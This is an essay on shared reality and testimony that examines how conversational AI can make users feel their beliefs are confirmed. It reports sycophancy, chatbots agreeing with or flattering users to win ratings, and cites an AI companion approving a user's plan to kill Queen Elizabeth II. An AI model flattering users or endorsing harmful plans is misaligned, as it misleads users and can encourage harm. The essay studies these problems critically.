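# How conversational AI takes part in building shared reality

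## What does it mean to share a reality with someone?

A person who hears a faint ringing will often ask someone nearby whether they hear it too. The answer helps the person tell whether the sound comes from something around them, such as a phone or a pipe, or may be in their own ear. Osler (2025) takes this example from her own life in *Hallucinating with AI*, a philosophical paper on chatbots and delusion. She has tinnitus, and asking her partner helps her learn whether the noise comes from outside or her condition is getting worse.

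People check many kinds of judgement with others. They work out with colleagues what to make of a new employee, and they take cues from friends about films, candidates and religious questions. Social psychologists call the result of a successful check a *shared reality*, the experience of having the same belief, feeling or judgement about something as another person. *Social verification* is another party's confirmation of a judgement one has already made. As early as 1950, Leon Festinger argued that people experience their opinions as valid when others sufficiently like themselves hold them too.

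Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, defined the idea by four conditions. To show how badly people do without other minds, they cite Richard Byrd, who chose to spend six months alone at an Antarctic weather station and developed severe depression and hallucinations. A faulty stove was also poisoning Byrd with carbon monoxide, which weakens the example. By "reality" they mean what a person experiences as real, whether or not an outside observer could corroborate it. They think people want that experience so much that they sometimes prefer less accurate knowledge if it gives them a firmer sense of knowing.

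### The four conditions

To share a reality, two people must have an inner state in common, such as a belief, a feeling or an evaluation. Matching behaviour is not enough. Two listeners who clap at a politician's speech have a shared reality only if each infers from the clapping that the other approves of the politician. Echterhoff and colleagues contrast this with a girl who feels mocked when her teenage brother spends an evening copying her every gesture, including the way she nods along to her favourite song.

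The inner states must also be about the same thing. Suppose a man's wife has left him and a friend is sad to hear it. Both are sad, but the husband is sad about his wife's leaving and the friend is sad about the husband's pain. The friend's sadness is empathy, and it would become a shared reality if the friend came to feel sad about the wife's leaving.

Shared reality also depends on motive. An employee who adopts the boss's opinion of a job candidate to win favour agrees with the boss but has no shared reality with the boss, because the employee was never trying to find out what the candidate is like. Echterhoff and colleagues compare this to democracy, where people care how a group reached its consensus as well as what the consensus is. Motive is the hardest condition to verify from outside, because a flatterer and a sincere colleague may use the same words. The condition also seems to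 apply to each party separately. If the boss wants to understand the candidate and believes that the employee agrees, the boss can experience a shared reality that the employee does not.

Finally, the person has to feel the connection. Two strangers who hold the same opinion without knowing it don't have a shared reality. The feeling can rest on a mistake. In another of the 2009 paper's examples, a new member of a research lab finds the senior members arrogant, sees a second newcomer looking tense at a meeting, and concludes that she finds them arrogant too. The first newcomer has a shared reality until the second explains that the senior members are her academic idols and that she is always uneasy around people she admires.

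So a person can have a shared reality with someone who does not actually share it. This matters a good deal for chatbots, which may have no inner states to share.

### Why people want it

Echterhoff and colleagues describe two motives for sharing a reality, without claiming that the list is complete. *Epistemic motives* are the wish to understand the world, and *relational motives* are the wish to be connected to others. For example, a talkative new colleague might be sociable or boastful, and the behaviour alone does not show which. Once the rest of the office agrees on an answer, everyone is surer of it. They also feel closer to one another because they have found that they judge people by the same standards. The wish to understand is strongest when things are ambiguous.

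Higgins et al. (2021), in a later review also titled *Shared Reality*, argue that the two motives strengthen each other. When people find that someone else shares a belief, it begins to feel like a fact about the world rather than a private impression. Making sense of something together also brings two people closer and makes them more likely to turn to each other next time. When a close relationship ends, a person therefore loses both company and the partner who helped them work out what was going on.

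Sharing a belief does not guarantee that it is accurate. If two people misjudge a third, one conversation can both strengthen their friendship and make them more confident in their mistake.

### Relying on what other people know

Psychology can explain why confirmation convinces people, but whether it should convince them is a question for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how knowledge depends on others.

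Its central topic is *testimony*, which means learning something by being told it by someone who vouches for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares hearing that your team won last night from a friend who is a reliable sports reporter with hearing it from a stranger. Believing the friend is clearly justified, but believing the stranger is less clearly so. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot all come from testimony. Their opponents, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have some reason for doubt. Small children are an awkward case for reductionists, because they surely learn from what their parents say but have too little experience to have tested their parents' reliability. The opposing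 view has trouble with anonymous bloggers, since a general permission to believe seems to cover their claims too.

The assurance view holds that the value of testimony lies in the relationship between speaker and hearer. Someone who tells you that a shop is open invites your trust and takes responsibility for the claim. Critics object that an eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe the claim, even though nobody has assured her of anything. This objection is strong if the question is only whether the belief is likely to be true. It is weaker against the idea that a speaker who vouches for something is answerable if it turns out false.

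Much testimony comes from people whose reasons the hearer could not check even with effort. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburetor needs rebuilding. He doesn't have time to look into them all, and he doubts he could ever check relativity physics because he could not master freshman calculus. But he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe these things. Hardwig thinks this makes his beliefs rational, and that a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

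Experts are in the same position. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. He observes that many contributors to such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The arrangement works only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. If Ann believes something because Ben told her, and Ben believes it because Carl told him, but Carl was guessing, then Ann's belief is unsupported, however trustworthy Ben is.

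Hardwig goes further and claims that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the proposition, because learning that an expert has made the case for it does not strengthen that case. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this "no-evidence thesis". Hardwig had anticipated the objection and replied that most of his argument holds as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. His reply seems right, and the dependence is what matters here.

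Counting the people who agree can mislead when their views are not independent. *Independence of sources* is the degree to which sources that agree could each have gone wrong separately. If two people each get a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong one time in ten, work separately, and are not led astray by anything common to both, they will both be wrong about one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second simply repeats the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second adds no evidence, though a listener who does not know about the copying will still count two witnesses. Most real cases fall in between, as when two newspapers rewrite the same press release and each make one phone call. Hardwig advises checking a doctor by asking other doctors, which is sound as long as they did not base their opinions on what the first one said.

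Something similar holds for communities. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, summarize earlier work in which groups inquire better when members take different approaches and do not converge too early. They add that testimony stays reliable partly because listeners adjust their trust to the competence and goodwill of a source they can identify.

Sometimes the other person disagrees, and philosophers have concentrated on disagreement between equals, meaning people who are equally well placed to get the answer right. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Christensen, is a restaurant bill that five friends split evenly with a 20 percent tip. One works out in his head that each owes $43. Another, who has been just as reliable at such sums, gets $45. Christensen holds the equal weight view, that the first should become much less confident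 and treat the two answers as about equally likely. He does not mean that they should settle on $44. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that a person may sometimes keep their original belief, for instance because they have evidence they cannot share, such as how something looked or sounded.

The problem with that reply is that the other person has private evidence too. Richard Feldman imagines two people at a window, one of whom seems to see the dean on the quad while the other sees nobody. Neither can give the other the experience, and Feldman thinks both should lose confidence. The ringing noise is a similar case, and a friend with good hearing who says they don't hear it has given a real reason for doubt. Outside such simple cases, people seldom know whether the other person is as well placed to judge as they are, which makes the rule harder to apply to a quarrel about politics than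 to one about a bill.

### True, justified and confirmed

A belief is true if it matches how things are. It is justified if the person who holds it has good reasons for it. It feels confirmed if somebody else appears to share it. These often go together, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Truth, justification and another person's agreement don't always go together. Suppose the ringing is tinnitus, and the friend hears nothing but says yes out of politeness. The hearer's belief that a phone is ringing is then false, though it feels confirmed, and it may well be justified, since the hearer had no reason to doubt a friend who is usually honest. Osler imagines someone denying that they can see the mug in front of her. Her belief in the mug would be true and strongly justified, but the denial would still shake her sense that the two of them share a world. A lucky guess can be true without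 being justified or having anyone else agree with it.

People notice the feeling of confirmation most directly of the three, so they tend to use it in place of the other two. This is often reasonable, and it works when the other person has looked for themselves and would have said no if the answer were no.

### What a chatbot is

A *chatbot*, or conversational AI, is a system built on a large language model that answers in ordinary dialogue. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it produces an answer by continuing the conversation a word or part of a word at a time. A model with only this training will continue almost any text, whether or not the result is useful. So developers add a stage in which people compare alternative answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers typically train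 a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Today they combine this with other methods, such as ratings from AI models and automatic checks on mathematics and code. Training on ratings does much to make chatbots helpful and polite, but it also favours whatever answers raters like. If raters like being told that they are right, the chatbot becomes more likely to tell users that they are right. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called *sycophancy*.

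Chatbots also agree with users because they usually have no information about a user's life except what the user has typed, and this would still be true if developers removed all flattery. Osler describes asking Claude how to get hold of a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. A brother or sister would have known whether there was any money, but Claude had only her message, so its answer assumes the money exists and suggests sensible steps, such as talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer.

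A chatbot can also respond immediately to a typed description of the ringing with a friendly, well-informed list of likely causes, but it has not listened to the room. Osler worries that such replies can still give people the sense that someone else has confirmed how things are.

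## How does another person's agreement change a belief?

Whether a reply like that can change a belief depends on how agreement affects people in general, and most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people interact with each other. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif put groups of people in a completely dark room and asked them to judge how far a small light moved. The light was fixed and only seemed to drift, probably because of the viewers' eye movements. Members of each group soon converged on similar answers, which differed from group to group. People kept to their group's answer when they later judged alone.

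Sherif's volunteers were forming a view together about something none of them could make out. At other times, a person already has a view and wants to check it. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) takes this distinction from earlier psychologists. One of them, Russell Fazio, found that people still forming a view tend to prefer a partner similar to themselves, while people checking one tend to prefer someone different. The second preference is sensible, since someone different is less likely to have made the same mistake.

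Experiments on shared reality fall into the same two groups. In some, a speaker learns the listener's opinion before forming their own, which then shifts towards the listener's. In others, the speaker commits to a judgement first and then hears that someone agrees.

### Describing Michael to Armin

A professor who thinks that a colleague likes a new graduate student will probably describe the student's behaviour in class kindly. Psychologists call this adjustment to the listener's attitude *audience tuning*. Higgins and Rholes found in 1978 that speakers' own memories and judgements then drift towards the version they tuned to the audience, which became known as the *saying-is-believing effect*.

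Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll repeated the procedure with students in Cologne. An experimenter told each student that they would read about a man named Michael and describe him in writing to another volunteer, Armin, who would try to pick Michael out from among 30 other people. The experimenter told some students, as if in passing, that Armin knew Michael and seemed to like him, and told others that Armin didn't seem to like him. The student then read six short passages about Michael's behaviour. Each passage fitted a flattering word and an unflattering one about equally well, such as "adventurous" and "reckless". The student wrote the description without using Michael's name and, some time later, was asked to write down the original passages as exactly as possible. Two coders who did not know what the student had heard about Armin scored both texts from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely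 positive).

In the 1978 study, people who thought the listener liked the man wrote kinder descriptions of him and later remembered the original description as kinder too. Their memory shifted even when Higgins and Rholes first tested it two weeks later. It did not shift in people who knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a message but never wrote one. So speakers must put their description into words for their memory to change, as well as know what the listener thinks.

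That result may be due to rehearsal, since someone who has just called Michael adventurous recalls that word more easily than the passage that prompted it. To test whether rehearsal fully explained the result, Echterhoff and colleagues kept the writing task the same and changed what happened afterward. Ten minutes after the students finished their descriptions, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had identified Michael and others that he had not. Both groups had slanted their descriptions about equally, so rehearsal should have affected their memories equally. But only the students who heard that Armin had succeeded remembered Michael with the same slant as their descriptions.

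A second experiment gave no feedback and changed whether Armin was a fellow student at the university or a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school. The students slanted their descriptions for both, but their memories shifted the same way only when he was a fellow student. A third experiment combined the two changes. The table gives the average score of what the students remembered, and the last column gives the size of the bias.

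| Experiment and condition | Armin likes Michael | Armin dislikes Michael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: identified | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1: not identified | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2: fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2: hairdressing trainee | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3: fellow student, identified | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3: fellow student, not identified | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
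| 3: trainee, identified | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3: trainee, not identified | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The researchers attribute the bias to *epistemic trust*, meaning trust in someone as a source of knowledge. Just before the recall task in the second and third experiments, they asked the students whether one could trust Armin's judgement of other people. Trust was higher when Armin was a fellow student in the second experiment, and higher after success in the third. It also predicted the bias better than the feedback or Armin's group did. In the third experiment, the tone of the description correlated with the tone of the memory among students with high trust (0.44) but not among those with low trust (0.01). The researchers also measured mood, but it did not explain the bias.

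I would not lean hard on the difference between the student and the hairdresser, though it is a plausible one.

In the third experiment, Armin's group no longer made a statistically reliable difference to the bias, and news of success partly restored the bias even for the trainee. A trainee hairdresser differs from a university student in status and education as well as in group, so the experiments cannot show which of these differences lowered the students' trust. The effect of feedback is better supported because it appeared twice.

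The samples were small, at 65, 66 and 127 students. By 2005 at least five other papers had reproduced the basic saying-is-believing effect, though Higgins was an author of three of them. In one of the other two, Alexander Todorov found that when he openly instructed people to slant their descriptions to suit the audience, their impressions of the man were no longer biased, but their memories still were. Knowing why they said something seems to protect people's judgement from this bias better than it protects their memory.

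### Hiring with Mike

In these experiments the speaker had no opinion of Michael before hearing Armin's. Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff (2026), in *If you agree with me, it must be true*, studied what happens when people form their own opinion first. They ran four online experiments with a total of 1,342 people, none of whom had worked in recruitment. Each participant picked one applicant from each pair for a middle-management job, alongside a partner called Mike in the first three experiments and Jessie in the fourth. In the first two experiments, every applicant had a photograph and a short profile with two good points and two bad ones, so that neither choice was obviously right. After each choice, the participant saw whom the partner had picked. Over five rounds, the partner agreed four times with some participants and disagreed four times with the others.

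Mike and Jessie were computer simulations that the researchers presented as other participants, with a greeting by name and dots that jumped on the screen while the partner was supposedly deciding. The program agreed or disagreed with the participant according to a schedule, so its agreement carried no information about the applicants. Participants learned about the simulation only at the end, so the experiments measured how people respond to agreement from someone they believe is a person.

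In the first experiment, people whom Mike had mostly agreed with rated their sense of shared reality with him at 5.70 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.59 for the others. They also trusted his opinion of the applicants more (5.63 against 3.44) and were keener to spend time with him (5.33 against 4.42). Their trust was somewhat circular, because their only evidence that Mike was a good judge was that he had agreed with them.

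To test whether agreement also changed people's impressions of the applicants, the researchers showed each photograph again with one good trait and one bad one, and asked participants to pick the one that described the applicant better, as quickly as they could. Participants with an agreeable Mike picked the good trait for 84.4 percent of the applicants they had chosen and 76.1 percent of those they had rejected. With a disagreeable Mike, the figures were 77.7 and 77.8 percent, so choosing an applicant made almost no difference to how participants described him.

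The first experiment showed the chosen face twice when Mike agreed, which could have biased the result because people tend to like faces they have seen more often. The second experiment showed both applicants every time and found a smaller effect in the same direction. The third showed only the faces, without the profiles. Agreement still increased the contrast between chosen and rejected applicants on traits that mattered for the job, such as competence, but not on irrelevant ones, such as sentimentality. A further study, in the supplementary material, mixed both kinds of trait for the same participants and gave unexpected results. The researchers think the mixture distracted people from the task.

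Agreement did not reliably make people answer faster. People who heard it answered faster in the first experiment but not in the second, and across the first three experiments combined, they were faster only for applicants they had chosen.

The fourth experiment tested whether agreement strengthens memory of particular traits or only a general sense of having picked well. Its profiles stated some traits outright and implied others, and participants answered yes or no to one trait at a time. Both predictions that Masi and colleagues had registered in advance failed. Agreement did not strengthen the traits from the profiles more than unrelated ones, and the general effect appeared not in the planned analysis but only in an exploratory one that scored the answers as in the earlier experiments. But participants said yes to about half of the traits, whether or not the profile had mentioned them.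 They seem to have remembered very little about the applicants, so the experiment was a poor test of how agreement affects detailed memories.

A larger problem is that the experiments compare a partner who mostly agreed with one who mostly disagreed, and none includes a partner whose choices stayed hidden. The difference in results could therefore come from agreement making people surer, disagreement making them doubt, or both. The first experiment's figures are compatible with disagreement causing much of the difference, since people whose partner mostly disagreed showed no preference for their own choices. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the information in a second opinion from the effect of being personally affirmed.

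Over the first three experiments, agreement raised the sense of shared reality by about 3.1 standard deviations, but the consistency of people's impressions by only about 0.36. Four matching clicks from a stranger can make someone feel that the two of them see things the same way, but they change the person's judgement much less.

### Couples and strangers

In *Merged Minds*, Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues (2021) studied *generalized shared reality*, the sense of sharing thoughts and feelings with a particular person about the world in general. They measured it with statements such as "We frequently think of things at the exact same time." In one of their nine studies, they also asked 186 people in relationships whether they and their partner had ever, in some sense, merged their minds. Eighty-two said yes, 84 said no, and 20 had no idea what the question meant.

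In three diary studies, students reported nightly for five nights on someone they saw daily. They felt closer to that person on days when they felt more shared reality, even after the researchers controlled for how close they had felt the day before.

In another study, pairs of strangers typed to each other online for 12 minutes to work out what was happening in two ambiguous pictures. Coders who did not know the hypothesis counted remarks such as "I totally agree" and moments when the two said the same thing at once. Pairs who did more of this reported a stronger general sense of shared reality. People who reported more shared reality said they had "clicked", trusted their partner's judgement of the pictures more, and were more certain of their own. The link with certainty remained after the researchers allowed for how much the two thought they agreed about the pictures.

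This part of the work is correlational, so it may be that people who already feel sure of their reading of a picture find the conversation easier. It's also impossible to tell whether the extra certainty was justified, because the pictures had no right answer.

In the last study, an experiment with couples, both partners silently rated fabrics, foods and colours. Each couple then received a score for how similarly they experienced the world, attributed to a fictitious program called Calibrix. Some couples were given an overlap of 31.8 percent and others 82.4 percent, against a supposed average of 57.1. Afterwards, the couples talked about a set of images for ten minutes. Among couples who started with a strong sense of shared reality, those given the low score agreed aloud more, finished each other's ideas more, and brought up more private jokes and shared memories than those given the high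 score, but they were no more affectionate. Couples who started with a weaker sense of shared reality showed no such pattern.

Rossignac-Milon and colleagues conclude that people work to restore a shared reality when something threatens it. Perhaps some couples compared notes on the fabrics, but the behaviour that increased, such as sharing private jokes, brings back the feeling of agreement without showing whether two people find burlap equally rough.

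### Approval as a reward

In all these accounts, people interpret agreement. A simpler possibility is that people find agreement pleasant and repeat whatever earned it. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, built a mathematical model on that assumption alone.

Each simulated person, or agent, can voice one of two opinions and keeps a running value, Q, for voicing each. At every step one agent states an opinion to a random neighbour, who approves or disapproves according to the neighbour's own opinion. The agent then updates the value of the opinion it voiced:

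new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r

Here r is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The learning rate α sets how much a single response counts, and Banisch and Olbrich mostly use 0.05. Agents voice whichever opinion has the higher value, but one time in ten they voice the other.

Suppose an agent starts with a value of 0 for some opinion and a neighbour approves. The new value is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A second approval raises it to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, and a third to about 0.143. The value reaches about 0.40 after ten approvals in a row and about 0.92 after fifty, and it can approach 1 but never pass it.

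Now suppose the next neighbour disapproves. The value falls from 0.92 to about 0.83, and the agent needs 16 more approvals to return to 0.92, so rare objections matter a lot in this model. The value settles around 0.9 if 95 percent of responses are approving, around 0.6 if 80 percent are, and around zero if responses are evenly split. It reaches 1 only if every response is approving.

The agents have no evidence, and no opinion in the model is true or false. An agent sees only which opinion a neighbour voices, not how strongly the neighbour holds it, so a group of agents who all lean slightly one way can make one another completely certain.

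Banisch and Olbrich then placed 100 agents at random on a square and linked those who were close together. Neighbouring agents gradually aligned, and after 10,000 steps the population had split into regions that strongly held opposite opinions, even though a chain of links connected everyone. Such a split is stable if each agent has at least as many links to its own side as to the other. An agent with two neighbours on its own side and one on the other keeps its side's opinion, but only at a value of about a third. When they assigned the links at random, so that no local communities formed, the whole population agreed whenever the network was connected.

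The model shows that approval alone could produce strong convictions and opposed camps, but not that people learn opinions this way. The Cologne experiments are a reason to doubt its simplest version. Every neighbour's approval counts equally in the model, whereas the students' memories depended on whether they trusted Armin. Echterhoff and colleagues rejected a reward explanation of their results, partly because students trusted Armin less after he failed. They reasoned that a penalty should work only if it comes from someone whose judgement one respects. That argument is not decisive, since a person could blame the failure on both the description and Armin. The second experiment is better evidence against the reward explanation, because it gave no feedback and still found a difference. A learning rate that rose with trust would bring the model closer to these findings.

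### When disagreement helps

Talking things over can make people more accurate, although so far agreement has seemed only to make them surer. The best-known demonstration of this gain in accuracy is a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues.

In an experiment described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two people sat in a darkened room, watching separate screens that showed the same images. Six striped patches flashed for 85 milliseconds, and then six more. One patch in one of the two displays had slightly stronger contrast, and each person pressed a button to say which display it was in. If their answers matched, the experiment moved on. If they differed, the two talked for as long as they liked and settled on one answer. The joint decisions were significantly better than those of the better partner working alone, according to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*,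 a later account from within the team.

A made-up example shows how discussing disagreements can make two people more accurate. Suppose each partner is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are then right on 64 percent of trials, both are wrong on 4 percent, and they disagree on the remaining 32 percent. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they are right 80 percent of the time, the same as either alone. If talking leads them to the right answer in three disagreements out of four, they reach 88 percent. If it does so in only two out of five, they drop to about 77 percent. They never correct the 4 percent on which both are wrong, because they discuss only their disagreements. If one partner always gave the same answer as the other, they would never disagree and would stay at 80 percent.

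Two people can settle a disagreement well by going with whoever is more confident. If one of them blinked and the other saw the patch clearly, they only need to say so. *Does interaction matter?* cites a finding that always taking the more confident person's answer can produce the same kind of gain even when the people never interact. But Asher Koriat found that on questions where people tend to be confidently wrong, pairs still trust the more confident answer and do worse than individuals.

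Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) extend this from flashing patches to general knowledge in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*. They tested 105 pairs who answered questions alone, after seeing the partner's answer and confidence rating, or after talking. Talking improved accuracy most overall, but pairs in which both members were generally unsure of themselves gained just as much from seeing each other's answers.

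Working together also made people more confident, especially when both partners were habitually confident. Accuracy rose as well in this experiment, but Blanchard and colleagues list several earlier studies in which pairs became more confident but no more accurate. They suggest this may happen because the less confident partner usually gains more confidence than the other loses, so the pair can end up surer than its members were even when the conversation adds no new information.

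## Can a chatbot share a reality with a person?

In the hiring experiments, people felt that Mike saw things as they did, though he was a program. So a program's agreement can create the experience of a shared reality in someone who mistakes the program for a person. It is less clear whether people can have this experience when they know they are talking to a program, as most chatbot users do.

### The four conditions, applied to a chatbot

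Shared reality requires an inner state in common, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs. But like the newcomer who misread a tense colleague, a user who thinks a chatbot agrees with them could experience a shared reality even if the chatbot has no opinion.

What people can share with a chatbot depends partly on which inner states they credit it with. According to research reviewed in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people judge minds by their *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, and their *experience*, the capacity to feel, and they allow machines some agency but hardly any experience. If so, a user should find it easier to share a judgement with a chatbot, such as the view that a contract is unfair, than to share grief for a dog. Friendly design may reduce this difference. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational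 mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, people who talked to a warm chatbot credited it with a greater capacity for emotion than those who talked to a purely factual one did.

The two states must also be about the same thing. When a user complains about her sister and the chatbot agrees, her judgement is about the sister, while the chatbot's reply rests on three paragraphs she typed. This condition is easier to meet with a public subject such as a film, because the chatbot's training text includes the words of many people who saw it. Osler grants that in this sense chatbots draw on a world in common with their users.

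Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous wants to understand something, and someone who types out the day's news at midnight may want company. Either would meet the motive requirement for shared reality. The chatbot seems less likely to meet it, because a chatbot trained to please raters resembles an employee who flatters the boss. But the user, like the boss, could still experience a shared reality.

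Finally, the person has to feel the connection, and there is some evidence of this. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes a study in which 322 people chatted by text with a partner whom the researchers presented as human. Half were unknowingly talking to a character generated by a Google model. People felt equally close to both kinds of partner after small talk, but closer to the machine after talking about emotional subjects. In the other experiment, the warm chatbot also gave users a greater sense of belonging than the factual one. Both results are about closeness, though, and people can feel close to someone who sees things quite differently.

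The definition does not rule out a one-sided shared reality with a chatbot. The condition that both states concern the same thing is the most likely to fail, especially when people ask about their own lives.

### A tool that is also company

Osler explains the appeal of chatbots by two roles they play at once. One is as a thinking tool. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot that stores Otto's past conversations. When Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist. Perhaps the chatbot also generates a picture of him inside it. Otto then searches Manhattan for a place he seems to remember.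 In Osler's view, the error has entered the process by which Otto remembers, so he has acquired more than a false belief.

Unlike Otto's notebook, a chatbot can react to what someone writes in it. This gives it a second role, which Osler compares to that of a partner in a long marriage. When a couple reconstruct an old holiday, each adds details and assures the other that this is how it was. Osler calls a chatbot a *quasi-Other* when someone experiences it as a conversation partner while knowing that it is not a person. Users address it as "you" and come to feel that it has a steady personality and some relationship with them. How strongly they feel this probably depends on the task, since asking for computer code is less like having company than talking about one's day is.

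Osler thinks chatbots are so persuasive because they offer fluent, expert-sounding text and personal acceptance in the same reply. Readers get authority from an encyclopedia but no assurance that they are right to be upset, while a friend may give that assurance without knowing much about the subject. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whose AI companion responded approvingly to his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. She adds that a saved transcript may look like proof that someone else agreed.

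Other researchers describe a similar split. Sætra argues in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* that people consciously treat social robots as tools but unconsciously respond to them as partners. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, which examines how users feel about their AI companions, a man called Tim describes his relationship with some irony, as if not everything he said should be taken literally. Osler's argument, which rests on reported and imagined cases, makes the dual role plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the two roles together convince people more than either does alone.

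Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, had earlier argued that machines could help shape people's picture of the world without passing for human. They proposed a test based on the parlour game Categories. It has four to six players, at least one of them a machine, and everyone knows which players are machines. The players race to find a word beginning with a given letter for each of about a dozen categories. A word scores two points if nobody else wrote it, one if somebody did, and none if the players vote it down. If the letter is F and the category is fowl, a player who wrote "flamingo" may have to persuade the others to accept it.

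Alan Turing's imitation game, by contrast, tests whether a machine can pass as a person. Kennedy and Phillips wanted a model of *social construction*, the process by which people settle the categories they use to make sense of the world. What counts as money, unlike gravity, depends on what people accept, so a persuasive machine could affect it. Winning their game would show that a machine can influence how people categorize things, but not that the machine itself sees a flamingo as any particular kind of thing.

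### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Someone can feel that a chatbot agrees with them without having a good reason to believe what it says. Testimony gives people a reason to believe a claim when the speaker vouches for it, but many philosophers doubt that a chatbot can vouch for anything, or even that its words mean anything.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out three arguments that chatbots do not produce meaningful speech. Externalists hold that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right causal or social connection to it, as a person's use of "Paris" traces back through other speakers to the city. Mallory notes that they seldom explain why a chatbot trained on human writing is cut off from the causal chains behind that writing. Intentionalists hold that words get their meaning from a speaker's intention to make a thought known, which chatbots seem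 to lack. Conventionalists hold that meaningful speech follows conventions, which require the ability to do otherwise, so driving on the left can be a convention but a heart's pumping of blood cannot.

If these arguments are right, chatbot users may seem deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum drew that conclusion about users of ELIZA, his early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Mallory thinks she was engaged in make-believe. She could imagine a therapist while believing she was typing to a program, just as children can pretend the carpet is lava without believing it will burn them.

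Make-believe can also teach people facts. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pictures a boot and learns where Crotone is. Similarly, a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso plays along with a conversation and learns that it is Ouagadougou. Mallory calls this *quasi-testimony*. The account explains how someone can treat a chatbot as company without any false belief about what it is. It works less well when the stakes are high, since a user who phones a divorce lawyer on a chatbot's advice has stopped pretending. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, and argues only that users need not be.

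Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks the difficulty lies in the concept of testimony, which philosophers designed for people. They usually require a testifier to intend to inform, to be answerable for the claim, and to be something we can trust rather than merely rely on. As Annette Baier argued, people we trust can betray us, whereas a machine can only disappoint us. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can learn train times from them.

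A chatbot answers in sentences, so its output isn't much like a thermometer reading either. Freiman therefore proposed a separate category, *technology-based belief*, for what people learn from a machine that uses language. He later added AI-testimony, which has three requirements: the output must contain a claim, no other person may be directly involved in producing and delivering it, and the hearer must perceive it as similar to human speech. Responsibility for errors stays with the people and companies behind the machine.

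In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) objects that Freiman has not said when a technology-based belief is justified. Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the recipient takes the output. A user who asks for the 39th president of the United States and accepts "Jimmy Carter" takes the answer at face value and treats the chatbot as a testifier. A novelist who asks for a plot, gets one about a haunted lighthouse, and concludes that haunted lighthouses must be a cliché treats the chatbot as an instrument. People sometimes treat one another as instruments too, as when a doctor starts to worry because a patient insists that he is fine.

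Taking answers at face value need not mean taking all of them. Iizuka gives a simple model in which a chatbot makes a true claim with probability *a*, and the user correctly tells true claims from false ones with probability *b*. The user believes whatever seems true and ignores the rest. The chance that a belief formed this way is true is then:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a chatbot is right 60 percent of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the answers the user accepts will be right (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04)). If the user judges no better than a coin toss, the figure is 60 percent, the same as the chatbot's own accuracy. On a subject where the user judges correctly only 30 percent of the time, it falls to about 39 percent, so the user would do better to accept every answer than to pick among them.

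Iizuka doubts that anyone knows how reliable users' judgement is in practice. People have learned to notice when other people are bluffing, but a chatbot may not give the same signs, and a user who half-forgets that it is a machine may look for the wrong ones.

Focusing on the recipient seems the most useful approach for ordinary chatbot use, because two people can read the same answer and rely on it in quite different ways. But treating a chatbot as a testifier does not make it answerable for what it says. If a friend says she hears the ringing too but was not listening, the person she told has a complaint against her. If a chatbot gives the same false assurance, that person can at most complain to its developer.

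### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

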